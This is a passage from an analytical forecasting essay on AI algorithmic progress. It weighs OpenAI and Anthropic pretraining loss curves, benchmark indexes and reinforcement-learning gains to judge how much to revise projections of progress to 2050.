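If gw is right, the sensible rate to use is the average over the slow and fast periods together. That average has been about 0.06 per year since GPT-4o, which is two to three times the slow rate and a little over a third of the fast rate.

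### Why benchmark scores didn't speed up as well

Post-training can't directly explain the fall in loss, because OpenAI measured its models before post-training. But progress did move between stages. TheZvi points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

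If better pretraining had been added to equally fast progress in post-training, benchmark scores should have risen faster in 2026 too. Techkoll reports that METR found no such change in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or in METR's own capability index. In a note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation: models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance by working through a problem at length. A model can improve at this and score higher even if its log-perplexity barely changes. Both indexes let models use output tokens flexibly, so they capture both kinds of progress.

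For example, suppose benchmark scores rose by 14 points in 2025, with 2 points from better prediction and 12 from better use of output. Suppose they rose by 14 points again in 2026, with 10 from better prediction and 4 from better use of output. The loss curve would bend sharply, but the benchmark trend would stay straight, so a forecaster would have no reason to change the overall rate.

METR calls this a possible explanation, and its notes go through less review than its reports. Another possibility is that progress accelerated and the benchmarks didn't show it. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so these tests can't show much further improvement. In METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say the capabilities that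 matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving older and newer models the same small number of output tokens on tasks that none of them can fully solve. If METR is right, the rise in scores under that limit should speed up in 2026 along with the fall in loss. If the rise sped up just as much with unlimited output on harder tasks, the existing indexes were probably missing real progress.

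### Anthropic's curve and its use of compute

Data from a second company help to show whether a change was specific to OpenAI. On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. The two companies used different test data, so we can compare only the shapes of the curves. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

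This favours gw's account of a problem at OpenAI followed by a recovery, because an advance that everyone adopted in early 2026 should have bent both curves by similar amounts. OpenAI may still have found something its rivals didn't have, which would be hard to distinguish from a recovery without OpenAI's compute figures.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Outsiders had assumed they used far more. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Claude models below 10²⁶ used less than five times as much. If frontier compute had grown 5× per year since GPT-4 came out in 2023, a 2026 model would have used about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

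Anthropic's progress therefore owes more to algorithms and data, and less to bigger training runs, than outsiders thought. If an outsider estimated that a model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and it actually used 10²⁶, the estimate of its efficiency was five times too low. But this raises the estimated rate of progress only if the error grew over time. If outsiders had also overestimated the compute of every earlier Claude model fivefold, the rate would stay the same. Some of these models may also have learned from larger ones, in which case part of the compute saving is catch-up gain.

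Anthropic's next results will need the third check as well. Faisal reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. If research continued during the delay, the next model will come later and improve by more than usual, even if the rate of discovery hasn't changed.

### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, which METR tracks, sped up by 40% in October 2024. In another Epoch AI analysis, the best scores have risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning.

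Both measures show a change in the same direction, but they differ on its size. The April date is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because a fit that joins two straight lines can place the bend too early when the data contain a sudden step. The fitted date therefore can't identify the cause by itself.

Loss data are more informative. Faisal gives these figures from Kaplan's article, with the scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

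| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI's own scores for o1 and o3 are 142.7 and 147.1, so the two versions of the index are close but not identical. A rise of 22 points at the same loss shows that better pretraining wasn't the cause. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss as each other, but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan attributes gains like these largely to large-scale reinforcement learning.

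The fourth check therefore explains most of the 2024 jump, but it doesn't separate better methods from more compute in the new stage, which had used very little compute at first. Suppose a company raises reinforcement learning's share of training compute from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for that stage grows 50-fold relative to the total. After that, the share can at most double, so this source of rapid growth has to end.

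Better post-training has continued to help since then. Ivanov found that open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 gained 6.9 ECI points per year at fixed perplexity, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points per year. A single advance that every model already had in January 2025 wouldn't produce a steady gain for the next 18 months, but larger budgets, longer answers, or developers adopting the same methods at different times could.

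### Whether each company sped up once

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist bases an argument on adoption at different times. The best ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, mainly because progress sped up at OpenAI, whose models led the field at the time. Anthropic's scores showed no such change that year. They began rising about twice as fast in late 2025, and Anthropic then took the lead.

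OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up about twofold, once. A forecaster looking only at the best score might count these as two successive accelerations and expect a third, but two successive doublings would have the frontier advancing four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the later change may simply be Anthropic adopting large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI.

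This is a good reason not to attribute all of Anthropic's acceleration to automated research. It doesn't explain everything, though, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which reinforcement learning wouldn't directly cause. The Claude Sonnet models had already gained ten points at nearly constant loss by early 2025, so post-training wasn't new to Anthropic later that year, although it may have become much larger. nostalgebraist also describes the data as sparse and noisy.

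If late adoption is the cause, Anthropic's gains should appear mainly after pretraining, and other developers should each show one similar acceleration when they scale up reinforcement learning. If AI assistance is the cause, pretraining efficiency should improve too, and progress should keep speeding up as the assistants get better.

The estimated change in rate also depends on whether the forecaster allows for a jump. METR argued that a jump alone did not explain Anthropic's capability scores, and estimated that progress had sped up to about twice the earlier rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph of the scores and found that a jump when Anthropic developed its Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the data quite well. The difference between the two rates hardly matters for the next year, but in a forecast that starts from 3×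 per year, it would change the gain by 2050 by 4.2 OOM if the faster rate lasted.

### What to change in a projection to 2050

How long a faster rate lasts matters far more than the size of the first jump. The next table uses a baseline of 3× algorithmic progress per year from 2026 and shows four ways to interpret a sudden improvement.

| Reading of the jump | Gain by 2050, no ceiling | Year it reaches a 5 OOM ceiling |
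|---|---|---|
| Algorithms are improving as before | 11.5 OOM | 2036 |
| A single extra 10× advance in 2026 | 12.5 OOM | 2034 |
| Progress is twice as fast for two years | 12.4 OOM | 2034 |
| Progress is twice as fast until 2050 | 22.9 OOM | 2031 |

A single advance and a two-year burst have almost the same effect. Only the permanent change makes a large difference, and eight or nine months of data can't show that a change will last 24 years. Research inputs would also have to keep growing fast enough to support it. A forecaster could still give permanently doubled progress some probability. A 10% chance adds about 1.1 OOM to the expected gain by 2050 if there is no ceiling, and nothing if there is a ceiling of 5 OOM.

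OpenAI's loss figures justify undoing any reduction a forecaster made because pretraining seemed to have stalled. They also justify a wider range for the next few years, since OpenAI may have found something its rivals lack. But they don't justify doubling the long-run rate, let alone multiplying it by seven.

The 2024 case supports a somewhat larger change, but only in forecasts based on benchmarks or practical tasks. Such a forecast can count reasoning models as one large advance in the random-jump model and also include a few more years of gains from post-training. Including those gains would count them twice if the forecast's starting rate comes from benchmark data since 2024, which already contain them.

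OpenAI's next figures should help show which explanation is right. From 0.76, log-perplexity would fall in a year to about 0.74 at the rate before 2026, about 0.70 at the average rate since GPT-4o, or about 0.60 at the recent rate. A result near 0.60 would be hard to attribute to old research finally reaching a product. It would be good evidence of faster algorithmic progress if OpenAI also showed that its training compute hadn't grown unusually fast.
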